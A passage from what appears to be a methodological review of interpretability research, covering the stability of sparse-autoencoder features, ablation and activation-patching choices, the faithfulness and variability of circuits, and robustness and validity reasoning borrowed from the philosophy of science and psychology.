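Comparing two runs can't show whether a feature missing from one of them appears in most runs or almost none. Gerasimov and colleagues therefore trained 96 TopK SAEs with different seeds on layer 7 of GPT-2. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a feature whose decoder vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. They call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%.

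The average feature reappeared in about 75% of runs, so two runs here shared far more features than in Paulo and Belrose's study of Pythia. Part of the gap may come from their matching rule, which also required the encoder directions to match. The model, the part of the network and the dictionary size differed too. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison of SAE types, 52% of the features in this setup were stable and 10% unstable. In their comparison of models, the figures for what appears to be the same setup were 45% and 8%.

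They then tested how much each group matters by removing features. Unstable features are active less often (on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones), so they removed four unstable features for every stable one. Removing the stable features still did much more damage to the SAE's reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions when it used that reconstruction. The damage to the reconstruction is partly expected, because an SAE is trained to reduce squared error, and the directions that reduce it most are also the ones that training determines most reliably. The effect on GPT-2's predictions is more informative, because the SAE wasn't trained to preserve them.

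Stable and unstable features also respond to different things. Automatic descriptions mention a substring for 39% of unstable features and 11% of stable ones. Typical unstable features respond to words that begin with "Tro" or contain "cran", while typical stable ones respond to phrases such as "so as to" or to words about peace and calm.

Unstable features still share structure across runs. Together, they span a smaller part of the space of hidden states than an equal number of stable features, and the main directions of that part in one run describe the unstable features of other runs almost as well as those of the same run. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that each run divides up the same region differently. They demonstrated this with synthetic data made from 100 known directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The SAEs found the other 80 in nearly every run, but a given direction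 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Any two different directions in a plane can be combined to reach every point in it, so the data hardly favour one set over another.

In GPT-2, the region is much less confined than a plane. Its effective dimension, a measure of how many directions the features use, is 59% to 65% of the full 768, or roughly 450 to 500 dimensions, compared with about 80% for stable features. Two runs can therefore agree on the region more easily than the synthetic example suggests. Better evidence of this agreement comes from a classifier that learned to recognise unstable features in one run from their directions alone and did about equally well on other runs.

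Two runs may share such a region without there being a fixed way to translate one run's features into the other's. Li tried to imitate each feature with a weighted sum of all the features in the other SAE. Among pairs that did not have both cosines above 0.7, the weighted sum passed the output test at most 11 times in each setting.

Together, these studies count against the claim that SAE features are generally arbitrary. In GPT-2, about half of them reappear in almost every run and carry most of the signal. Another tenth are arbitrary as individual directions but belong to a region that reappears. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few features were stable there, although many had descriptions that predicted their activity well. Stability therefore reflects something GPT-2 learned, but a good description may not.

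But stability across seeds doesn't mean that a feature is one of the model's own units. SAEs trained from different seeds share the same objective, so if that objective favours "blue square" over "blue" and "square", "blue square" can be perfectly stable. Stability also depends on the type of SAE. With ReLU SAEs, the stable share rose to between 76% and 81% and almost no features were unstable, but the reconstruction was worse than with TopK SAEs at similar sparsity. The higher stable share therefore probably doesn't mean that GPT-2 has more real features.

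### A theory of atomic features

Peng and colleagues accept that SAEs vary but argue that a fixed set of features lies behind them. They postulate that a model represents an input $x$ as

$$f(x) = A\,z(x),$$

where the columns of $A$ are "atomic" directions and $z(x)$ states how strongly each atom is present, with at most $K$ present at once. If the inputs are varied enough, they prove, no other dictionary can describe the model exactly with a smaller $K$. An exact dictionary with fewer entries would need at least $2K$ of them for some inputs.

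Real SAEs have far fewer entries than the model has atoms, and they reconstruct imperfectly. The main theorem covers this case. A nearly optimal dictionary of size $m$ approximately recovers atom $i$ if

$$p_i \geq C\,T(m),$$

where $p_i$ is the share of inputs that contain the atom, $T(m)$ is the combined share of all atoms less common than the $m$ most common, and $C$ is a constant. Larger dictionaries should therefore keep the common atoms and add rarer ones. A general feature may vanish when it splits, but it should come back in a large enough dictionary, as the feature for an initial "a" did.

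Peng and colleagues tested this with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 features. As the theory predicts, about 70% of the features at size 4,096 had counterparts in every larger SAE. Common features were much more likely to persist than rare ones. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their features. The directions found by principal component analysis, an older method, overlapped by at most 15% and usually by about 1%.

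The theory could also reconcile opposing accounts of scale. Paulo and Belrose wrote that SAEs seem to diverge as they grow, because the share of features common to two seeds falls. In the Gemini SAEs, this share falls from 92% to 54% between sizes 512 and 32,768, but the number of shared features rises from 470 to 17,856. Both trends are consistent with a core of shared features that grows with SAE size and a fringe of unshared features that grows faster.

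The predictions are loose, however. The theorem doesn't give the value of $C$, so it doesn't predict 70% or any other figure. If the frequency of the $i$-th most common atom is proportional to $1/i^2$, the theorem guarantees on the order of $\sqrt{m}$ atoms, with an unknown constant factor. For a dictionary of 4,096, $\sqrt{m}$ is 64, while the SAE had 2,974 persistent features. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is weak, and their simulations recover many more atoms than it guarantees. A result so far above the guarantee is compatible with the theory, but also with many other explanations.

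The theory's definition of a common feature doesn't depend on dictionary size, but it still depends on the sparsity level, $K$. The theorem assumes that the SAE uses the model's true $K$, which nobody knows. When Peng and colleagues raised the number of active features in the 4,096-feature Gemini SAE from 32 to 128, the share of persistent features fell from 73% to 59%.

The theory also does not determine when two features are the same. If a child feature such as "jazz" occurs only together with its parent "music", subtracting part of the parent's direction from the child's and raising the parent's activation to compensate leaves the reconstruction unchanged, and both features are still active on the same inputs. Peng and colleagues therefore prove only that an SAE recovers which inputs activate such features. This makes correlated activations a safer test than cosine similarity for matching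 features in a hierarchy.

The evidence so far comes from only two embedding models and mostly uses a cut-off of 0.7, though Peng and colleagues also tried values from 0.5 to 0.8. A stricter cut-off would be a sharper test. The theorem holds for any cut-off below 1, given a suitable $C$, so the most common features in large SAEs should also match at 0.96, the cosine Li needed to predict equal effects on the output.

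## Components defined by intervention: ablation, patching and circuits

Researchers can avoid arguing over scores by defining components by their causal effect. A head, neuron or feature belongs to the mechanism for a task if changing it changes how the model does the task. This definition is appealing because ablation has often corrected conclusions drawn from attention weights or activations. But researchers still have to decide what to change the component to, which inputs to use, which output to measure, and how much that output must change. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies on six such choices and found that no two matched on all six.

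Much of the evidence comes from one task, indirect object identification (IOI). The model reads a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" and should continue with "Mary". Wang et al. (2023) traced this behaviour in GPT-2 small to a circuit of attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others use this to steer attention away from John, and "name movers" copy the remaining name into the output. Two other heads, called "negative name movers", make the right answer less likely.

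### The replacement value

The simplest ablation sets a component's output to zero, but zero has no special meaning inside a network. Mean ablation instead uses the component's average output over a set of prompts, and resample ablation uses its output on one other prompt. Both remove only what varies between prompts. Suppose a head outputs 6 on IOI prompts where the answer is the first name and 4 where it is the second, for an average of 5. If an output around 5 makes later layers predict some name, zero ablation disrupts that prediction as well as the choice between names, while mean ablation disrupts only the choice. The average has to come from similar prompts, because the head's average over ordinary web text wouldn't be 5.

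Miller and colleagues show that this problem remains even when the model's algorithm is known. They used a tiny transformer compiled from a program that calculates what share of the characters so far are "x". One connection carries only the positions of the characters. Zero ablation destroys this information, but resample ablation preserves it because the positions are the same for every input, so the connection belongs to the circuit only under zero ablation. Conmy et al. (2023) had used the zero-ablation circuit as the ground truth for grading three search algorithms based on resampling, and all three appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues graded edge-based versions of the algorithms against the resample-ablation circuit, all three were perfect.

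Resampling can also add misleading information. In a task where Pythia 2.8B had to name an athlete's sport from three options, mean ablation of the whole model gave an accuracy of about 33%, the same as guessing. Resampling from athletes in other sports reduced it to 0%, because the replacement activations favored a wrong answer.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation for Interpretability*, propose replacing a component's output with the constant that harms the model's predictions least. Any other constant would do at least as much damage, so this is a sensible way to avoid exaggerating the component's importance, though the best constant still depends on the prompts.

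### How to corrupt the input

Activation patching usually takes three runs. The researcher records activations on a clean prompt, runs a corrupted prompt on which the model no longer gives the original answer, and then repeats the corrupted run with one component restored to its clean value. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, carried out the first systematic study of how to set up these runs. They compared two ways of corrupting a prompt, adding random noise to the key words and swapping them for similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" for "The Colosseum".

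Meng et al. (2022) used noise to argue that models recall facts in their early-middle feed-forward blocks. Zhang and Nanda also found a clear peak around layer 16 of GPT-2 XL with noise, but when they swapped words instead, the peak was two to five times lower and hardly stood out. On the indirect object identification (IOI) task, the two methods identified different sets of heads.

The researchers suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal workings. On clean IOI prompts, the name movers give 0.58 of their attention to the right name. Swapping names preserves this pattern with the roles reversed, but noise leaves attention split between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. When the researchers restored the heads that steer attention away from John, the model's preference for the right name recovered fully after a swap but only by about half after noise. These results are a good reason to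 prefer swaps for IOI, but they don't show that noise always exaggerates. On some arithmetic tasks, swaps produced the sharper peaks.

The results also depend on which words researchers corrupt. Zhang and Nanda missed most of the three name movers when they corrupted only the second "John", but found all three with almost every method when they corrupted the first "John" and "Mary". These results are compatible because corrupting the first "John" and "Mary" changes which names the model must copy, while corrupting only the second "John" mainly changes the clue about which name to choose.

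### What to measure in the output

A model gives each possible next token a raw score, or logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Suppose only two answers are possible, and ablation reduces the right answer's lead from 3 logits to 0.5. The lead shrinks by five sixths, but the right answer's probability falls by only about a third, from 0.95 to 0.62. Accuracy doesn't change, because the right answer still ranks first.

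Probability can also hide components that work against the right answer. In Zhang and Nanda's swap experiment, the original answer had an average probability of 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no head could lower it by more than 0.03. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average, which for a head that lowers the probability meant an effect below −0.027. One of the two negative name movers had an effect of −0.022 and went undetected, although measuring the logit difference between the two names revealed it. Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference for this reason, and because it ignores heads that merely raise the scores of all names. But a researcher studying why the model produces a name at all might want to include those heads.

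Changing the output measure can reverse a conclusion about which tokens matter most. Meng et al. proposed that the last token of a subject such as "The Eiffel Tower" matters most for recalling a fact. The table shows the total patching effect at that token divided by the total effect at the subject's middle tokens in Zhang and Nanda's experiments on GPT-2 XL.

| Corruption | Probability | Logit difference |
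|---|---|---|
| Swapped words | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The last token is ahead in three of the four cases, though only narrowly in one of them, and the middle tokens are ahead in the fourth.

### Nodes, edges and the faithfulness of a circuit

In most circuit studies, the nodes are attention heads and feed-forward blocks. Ablating a node changes the input to every later component that reads its output, whereas ablating an edge changes the input to only one. To test a whole circuit, researchers usually ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour remains, which they call the circuit's faithfulness. Wang et al. used

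$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{F_{\text{correct}} - F_{\text{incorrect}}}{M_{\text{correct}} - M_{\text{incorrect}}} \times 100\%,$$

where $F$ stands for the logits of the ablated model and $M$ for those of the full model. Their IOI circuit scored 87%.

Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit with different ablation methods. Wang et al. had described the circuit in terms of edges but tested it by ablating nodes, and ablating edges instead gave much higher scores. The test closest to Wang et al.'s hypothesis ablates edges at the token positions they specified. The median score on this test was well above 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than GPT-2 itself did. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, and ablating at all token positions lowered them further. Some combinations gave scores below 0%, meaning the circuit favoured the wrong name.

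The order of averaging also affects the score. Wang et al. averaged the logit differences over all prompts before dividing the circuit's average by the full model's. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the averages gives 89%, but averaging the two percentages (75% and 200%) gives 138%. Percentages can be enormous on prompts where the full model's logit difference is close to zero, and Miller and colleagues found some in the tens of thousands. The score also rose with the number of prompts used to compute the mean activations. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, a blog post on the same work, reports that about four prompts were enough to reproduce the 87%.

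The claim being tested determines some of these choices. Miller and colleagues point out that a claim about edges should be tested on edges, but such a claim doesn't determine whether to use mean or resample ablation. Their results don't undermine the evidence that these heads matter for IOI, but they show that "87% faithful" is nearly meaningless without a description of the test.

Later scores remained hard to compare. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 3.48 for one circuit and 0.07 for another, on a scale where 1 matches the full model. The paper attributes the high score to missing components that work against the measured behaviour. It also notes that Marks et al. (2024) had included roughly the first quarter of the model's layers in their circuits regardless of their measured effect. Average scores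 can also hide failures. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) searched for the inputs on which circuits did worst, and found that the IOI circuit and a circuit for completing Python documentation both diverged from the full model on ordinary examples of their own tasks.

### Joint effects and self-repair

Most studies decide which edges belong in a circuit by intervening on each edge separately, according to *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024). But separate effects may not add up to the joint effect. When Zhang and Nanda restored 3, 5 or 10 neighbouring feed-forward layers of GPT-2 XL together, the peak effect was 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the layers' separate effects. A window of layers can therefore look important even when no single layer in it does.

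The opposite problem is self-repair, in which later components compensate for an ablation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Wang et al. saw backup heads do this in the IOI circuit and that McGrath et al. (2023) called it the Hydra effect. Suppose a head adds 2.0 to the right answer's lead and a later backup head adds 0.3. If a researcher removes the first head and the backup's contribution rises to 1.8, the lead falls by only 0.5. Removing a minor head that adds 0.5 and has no backup would reduce the lead by the same amount.

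A small ablation effect can therefore mean that the model hardly uses a component, or that it uses the component but the rest of the model compensates when it is removed. Holding later heads at their original outputs during the ablation separates the two cases. In the example, the lead then falls by the full 2.0. This is the head's contribution in a normal run, while 0.5 measures how much the model depends on it.

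Two heads can also mask each other's effects without any repair. If each carries enough information to produce the answer, removing only one has no effect, but restoring either one in a corrupted run brings the answer back. If the answer requires both heads, removing either one destroys it, and restoring only one has no effect. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a guide by Heimersheim and Nanda, warns that the two directions of patching aren't symmetric. A researcher who only removes heads can miss the first kind of pair, and one who only restores them can miss the second.

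A reader commenting on *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* points out that someone who jointly ablates many nodes in a large network can choose them so that their effects cancel. A very small circuit can then produce the right answer even though the ablated nodes were important.

### The effect size for membership

Circuit studies use different thresholds for deciding which components belong to a circuit. Zhang and Nanda's rule of two standard deviations is relative, so a few heads with very large effects can raise the threshold for all the others. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) ranks edges by the size of their estimated effect and keeps the smallest set that reaches 80% of the full model's performance. ACDC goes through the edges in turn and removes each one that changes the model's output distribution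 by less than a threshold. When Makou and colleagues moved ACDC's threshold one step up or down, circuit size changed by a factor of two to three.

A circuit's size therefore depends on the threshold as much as on the model. Tigges and colleagues applied the same rule throughout, so they could still compare sizes, and they found larger circuits in larger Pythia models. They also found that the heads performing a given function changed during training, while the overall algorithm stayed the same.

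### How much discovered circuits vary

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample and ask how much it varies. They calculated the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 small on each IOI prompt separately. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often close to half its mean. Exact calculation is too slow for large models, so researchers commonly use edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates all the effects at once from gradients. With EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

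A circuit can be reliable despite this variation, because averaging over many prompts reduces the error. If the standard deviation is half the mean, an average over 100 independent prompts has a standard error of 5% of the mean. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the standard error is 10%. The circuit becomes unreliable when many edges have averages close to the cut-off, because small errors then determine which edges are included.

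Méloux and colleagues extracted circuits for indirect object identification, subject-verb agreement and a task where the model must give a later year than the one in the prompt. They used GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. They varied the data by drawing 100 bootstrap samples (random samples of the original prompts, with repeats), generating new datasets, or paraphrasing the prompts. They measured the overlap between circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. They also measured circuit error, the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

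| Change to the data | Average overlap | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap samples | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| New datasets | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 0.15 |

An overlap of 0.56 means two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their edges. Méloux and colleagues infer that mechanisms are more robust to changes in the prompts than to sampling noise. However, a new dataset of the same size should vary about as much as a bootstrap sample, so the gap between 0.56 and 0.79 suggests something else differed, perhaps the size of the datasets. The error for paraphrased prompts also isn't comparable with the others, because it excludes subject-verb agreement, where circuits in the instruction-tuned Llama had errors of about 0.75.

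Changing the method had larger effects. In the instruction-tuned Llama, Méloux and colleagues compared the circuits produced by seven combinations of estimator, averaging method and replacement value with a median circuit for each task. The lowest overlap was 0.071 for IOI and 0.086 for the year task. The circuits have only 3 to 33 edges. The IOI figure comes from circuits of nine and six edges that share one edge, and both disagree with the full model on more than two thirds of inputs. Because these two circuits barely reproduce the model's behaviour, their low overlap is weak evidence about circuits that do reproduce it.

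The year task is a better example. Its two circuits have 10 and 28 edges and agree with the full model about 80% of the time, yet they share only three edges. The difference in size alone would limit their overlap to 0.36, but it doesn't explain why the larger circuit lacks seven of the smaller one's ten edges.

The strength of the corruption also matters. When Méloux and colleagues added different amounts of noise to prompts for GPT-2 small, the overlap between circuits was most erratic at intermediate noise levels. They searched for circuits only with EAP and its variants, so other methods may be more stable.

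### Different circuits for the same task

Makou and colleagues tested whether circuits with different edges can still do the same thing. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten more words and then the same five words again, and the model had to produce the target. The words came from one of four frequency bands, from rare to very common, or from a mixture of all four. The researchers ran ACDC three times for each of the five conditions in each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 75 circuits.

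Makou and colleagues found that edges specific to one band's circuits also helped with words from other bands. Two results had suggested that the circuits were specialised. Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, by 0.013 to 0.032, a statistically reliable difference in every model, and many edges appeared in only one condition. The researchers added these band-specific edges to the core of edges found in all five conditions. Specialised edges should have helped mainly with words from their own band. In Pythia 1.4B, the added edges raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own band and by 0.733 on the others, or 97% as much. Across all five models, the figure ranged from 81% to 97%.

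Makou and colleagues could see this only because they scored circuits edge by edge. Many earlier studies used source-level scoring, in which a component with even one edge in the circuit keeps all its outgoing edges. If a head has 100 outgoing edges and the circuit contains 2 of them, source-level scoring leaves the other 98 intact. In Pythia 1.4B, the common core has an accuracy of about 0.12 when only its own edges remain, but about 0.97 under source-level scoring. Adding the band-specific edges can barely improve on 0.97, so a researcher can't tell whether they help one band or all of them.

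The study strongly supports its narrower conclusion that different circuits need not mean different mechanisms. The researchers also checked that their method can detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another, and confirmed by ablation that six of them used different components for the two rules. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated runs on the same rule, and the edges specific to one rule didn't help with the other.

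The title's claim of "one mechanism" goes further, and some of the evidence for it is weaker. In Pythia 1.4B, circuits found with common words were only 72% accurate on rare words, while circuits found with rare words were 92% accurate on common ones. Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to the rare-word circuits being larger. They also dismiss the small advantage that band-specific edges gave their own band (0.016 to 0.029) as an artefact of resampling, because it disappeared under zero ablation. But zero ablation left the larger models close to chance. Under mean ablation, the advantage was not statistically significant, but it was larger in the three largest models, at 0.05 to 0.07.

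Makou and colleagues also swapped hidden states between bands, and the model almost always produced the answer that belonged to the imported state. The swaps worked best in late layers, where the hidden state may already contain the answer, however the model found it. The common edges are better evidence of a shared mechanism. In models above 70 million parameters, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that the strict core lacked, and the strict core already included most of the induction heads in the larger models. However, the task was designed so that one copying rule works for every band, which made a shared mechanism likely. Similar results on subject-verb agreement add some support, but both tasks are simple.

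### Scores over a range of circuit sizes

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, avoid choosing a single circuit size. Each method must produce circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. The faithfulness of a circuit $C$ in a network $N$ is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is the logit difference and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything ablated. With $k$ as the share of edges in circuit $C_k$, the benchmark then combines the results into two scores:

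$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk .$$

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how well a method finds components that help with the task, so higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far a circuit's behavior is from the full model's, so zero is best. A circuit with a faithfulness of 1.4 improves CPR but worsens CMD. Separating the two metrics is useful because researchers had used "faithfulness" for both goals.

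The integrals give little weight to small circuits, which are the ones researchers usually want. Half of the weight falls on circuits with 50% to 100% of the edges, and only about 5% on circuits with less than 5%. Suppose one method has a faithfulness of 0 with up to 5% of the edges and 1 from 10% upwards. Its CMD is about 0.07. A second method has a faithfulness of 1 at every size except 20% and 50%, where it is 0.9. Its CMD is 0.06, almost as bad, although it finds a perfect circuit with 0.1% of the edges. A logarithmic scale for size would give small circuits more weight.

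The benchmark also has to fix most of the earlier choices to compare methods. It fixes the output measure and the alternative inputs used for patching, and Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that both help define the task. Methods that use those same inputs to search for circuits have an advantage. On IOI in GPT-2, EAP has a CMD (lower is better) of 0.03 when it uses them and 0.28 when it uses mean ablation. Methods that select nodes do worse than those that select edges, partly because the benchmark counts each node as all of its outgoing edges.

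A result from Mueller and colleagues is relevant to the proposal to define components by their causal effects. On IOI in Qwen-2.5, patching each edge exactly gave a CMD of 0.49, far worse than the 0.16 from EAP, which only approximates each edge's effect. They had to use fewer examples for exact patching, which may explain part of the gap. They also point out that the effects of patching edges one at a time may not predict what happens when many are ablated together.

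MIB ranks methods for finding circuits but doesn't determine which edges belong to a circuit. Two methods could get the same score while selecting different edges. The benchmark does include one model trained to implement a known IOI circuit, so researchers can check the edges directly, but they have no known circuit to check against in ordinary language models. To list the heads in GPT-2's IOI circuit, researchers still have to choose how large the circuit should be.

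## What agreement and disagreement between definitions show

No one has a list of an ordinary language model's true parts, so researchers can't check a definition against the right answer, but they can compare it with other definitions. If several rules for finding retrieval heads lead to the same conclusion, that conclusion seems less likely to come from a quirk of one rule. Philosophers of science call this reasoning robustness analysis and have argued for decades about how much it proves.

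### The argument from agreement

Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, pointed out that every mathematical model of a population contains false simplifications, so a biologist can't easily tell whether a result comes from the biology or from the simplifications. Levins proposed studying the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If they all give the same result, that result probably doesn't depend on any one simplification.

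Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, extended the idea from models to measurements, experiments and the senses. Besides looking for agreement, Wimsatt asks researchers to find the conditions under which it holds and to explain the cases where it fails. For definitions of components, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Several definitions measure the same property.
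2. Their errors are independent.
3. They support the same result.
4. The result is therefore probably not an artefact of any one definition.

Agreement between definitions is appealing as evidence because each independent definition that supports a claim makes the claim more likely to be true. Suppose, for illustration, that a claim has a 10% chance of being true before anyone tests it, and that each definition supports a true claim 80% of the time and a false one 20% of the time. Support from one definition raises the probability to 31%, and support from three independent definitions raises it to 88%.

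Agreement between definitions supports a paper's claim only if the definitions agree on that claim. Yang and Song's definitions of sink onset, for example, agreed on how early the hidden states signal a coming sink but not on how strong the signal is.

### Whether agreement is evidence at all

Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, rejected the argument on logical grounds. If all the models imply a result and one of them is true, the result must be true, but their agreement does not prove the result when every model is false or nobody knows whether any is true. Bycroft (2010), in *Going Outside the Model*, quotes them as saying that the idea of robustness "lacks proper definition".

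Levins replied in *A Response to Orzack and Sober* (1993) that useful models are neither wholly true nor wholly false. Each combines a common core $C$ with its own simplification $V_i$. If $C$ combined with each $V_i$ implies the result $R$, and the simplifications together cover every possibility, then $C$ alone implies $R$. In practice they never cover every possibility, but a wider range of simplifications gives better reason to attribute $R$ to $C$. Choosing the core and testing its predictions still require observation.

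Lehtinen, in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, grants part of the objection. Agreement among models adds no direct evidence about the world, though it shows which assumptions a result depends on. Agreement among measurements does add direct evidence, because each result is an observation. Lehtinen also notes that robustness only has to raise a claim's probability, not make the claim likely to be true. In the example above, the rise from 10% to 31% is real support, although the claim is still more likely false than true.

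Philosophers haven't settled whether agreement among models supports a claim in the same way as agreement among measurements. Dethier, in *The Unity of Robustness*, argues that it does, while Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, doubts that a leading account of robustness in experiments carries over to models.

Most interpretability work is closer to measurement. The result of an ablation follows from the network's weights by arithmetic, but nobody knows it before running the network, so we can reasonably treat it as an observation. SAEs are a mixed case because they are fitted to real activations but built on the assumption that each activation is a sum of a few directions. Two SAEs may agree because they share this assumption.

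### Errors that definitions share

Wimsatt mainly warns about false independence, and his example is group selection, the idea that natural selection can act on groups as well as on individuals. In 1978, Michael Wade reviewed twelve mathematical models of it. Almost all predicted that group selection would rarely matter, yet in Wade's own experiments with flour beetles it often overpowered individual selection. Wade then found that the models shared five unrealistic assumptions, each of which weakened group selection. Every model contained at least three, and five models contained all five. Some of the modellers were sympathetic to group selection, so hostility can't explain the pattern. Wimsatt blames shared habits of simplification, such as treating a group as a mere collection of individuals.

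A flaw shared by several definitions can remove most of the benefit of their agreement. In the numerical example, suppose half of each definition's 20% error rate comes from a flaw common to all three. All three will then support a false claim about 10% of the time, instead of 0.8%. Their agreement raises the probability of the claim to only 36%, compared with 31% from a single definition.

Different definitions of the same component often share flaws. For instance, Chen and colleagues' three scoring methods for knowledge neurons were all versions of integrated gradients. The copying, query-focused and contrastive scores for retrieval heads all use attention weights, so each would be too high for a head that attends strongly to the right passage but adds almost nothing to the hidden state.

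Levins's 1966 paper suggests a remedy for shared assumptions. Its first two models both showed that species in uncertain environments evolve to use a broad range of conditions, but both assumed that populations move towards the best possible state and ignored genetics. Levins therefore added a third model with explicit genes. Interpretability researchers can likewise list the assumptions their definitions share and add a definition without them. For example, an attention score and a patching score are a better pair than two attention scores, although any flaw in the prompts still affects both scores if they use the same prompts.

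Lehtinen points out that varying an assumption adds almost nothing if everyone already expected it to be irrelevant. Moving a threshold from 0.30 to 0.31 is usually such a variation. In *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, Schupbach defines useful variety by what it helps to explain, so a second method is worth adding if it can rule out a rival explanation of the first result. For example, if critics suspect that a head only appears important because its attention is sharply focused, an ablation would test this, but a second attention score would not.

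### Convergent and discriminant validity

Two definitions can also agree because both measure something other than the intended property. Psychologists have a standard check for this, described in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959). Campbell and Fiske observed that every test score mixes the trait of interest with effects of the method. Separating them requires at least two traits, each measured by at least two methods. A measure has convergent validity if it agrees with a different method for the same trait, and discriminant validity if it agrees less with measures of other traits.

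The table applies this to two kinds of attention head, using invented correlations across all 1,024 heads of a model. The attention method scores each head by where it attends, and the ablation method scores it by how much removing it harms performance on the relevant task. The figures in brackets are reliabilities, which are the correlations between scores from two halves of the prompts.

| | Induction, attention | Retrieval, attention | Induction, ablation | Retrieval, ablation |
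|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction, attention | (0.95) | | | |
| Retrieval, attention | 0.60 | (0.93) | | |
| Induction, ablation | 0.45 | 0.15 | (0.80) | |
| Retrieval, ablation | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 | (0.75) |

The two induction scores correlate at 0.45 and the two retrieval scores at 0.25, so both pairs converge to some extent. Campbell and Fiske's minimum requirement is that these correlations exceed those between scores that differ in both the kind of head and the method, which are 0.15 and 0.20 here. The induction scores meet this requirement easily, but the retrieval correlation is only 0.05 above the higher of the two.

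Both kinds of head fail a stricter requirement. The two attention scores correlate at 0.60 and the two ablation scores at 0.50, so scores depend more on the method than on the kind of head. Perhaps heads with sharply focused attention get high attention scores whatever the researcher is looking for. Noise explains little of the problem, because correcting 0.25 for imperfect reliability, by dividing it by the square root of 0.93 × 0.75, raises it only to 0.30. A researcher who had only the first two columns of scores might report that induction heads and retrieval heads are largely the same, even though much of the overlap comes from the method.

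Campbell and Fiske found this pattern in much of the psychology they reviewed. In a 1936 study by R. L. Thorndike, three parts of a test of social intelligence used questions on memory, comprehension and vocabulary. These parts correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, but each correlated at 0.31 to 0.48 with the same type of question in a test of general mental ability. The scores reflected the type of question at least as much as social intelligence, and the study became a classic example of poor discriminant validity.

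The same check reveals a gap in Yin and Steinhardt's comparison of induction heads and function vector heads. They identified induction heads by attention and function vector heads by intervention, so the small overlap between their lists could come from the difference in method or from a difference between the kinds of head. Their ablation experiments help separate these explanations because they apply one method to both groups. An intervention-based induction score would help more. For example, it could measure how much restoring a head's output restores copying in random text.

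Researchers should compute such a table over all heads, because a restricted sample lowers correlations, as Campbell and Fiske warn. Keeping only the heads that score near the top on either measure can even make the correlation negative. Two clearly different methods are enough to show convergence, but nobody can show that a measure is distinct from every other property, so the table shows only whether retrieval scores differ from induction scores.

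Instead of inspecting a table like this, later psychologists used statistical models to estimate trait and method effects. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* reports that these models often fail to reach a solution and that experts disagree on how to specify them. For a handful of head scores, reading the table is probably enough.

### Four explanations of disagreement

Campbell and Fiske expected that many pairs of methods would fail to agree. They suggested that one or both methods might not measure the trait, or that the trait might not be a single thing. Disagreement between definitions of a network component has four main explanations, which predict different results in the same experiment.

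Suppose two rules for identifying retrieval heads, A and B, each select 40 heads, with 20 in common. A researcher removes the 20 heads that only rule A selects, then, in a separate test, the 20 that only rule B selects.

| Explanation | Heads selected only by A removed | Heads selected only by B removed |
|---|---|---|
| Rule B is invalid | Retrieval suffers | No more harm than removing random heads |
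| The rules measure different properties | One behaviour suffers | A different behaviour suffers |
| The property has no sharp boundary | Mild harm, less than from the 20 common heads | Similar mild harm |
| The result depends on conditions | Harm mainly on prompts like those used for A | Harm mainly on prompts like those used for B |

The experiment can give misleading results if the common heads compensate for the removed ones. The researcher should also restore each group in a corrupted run, or remove it after removing the common heads.

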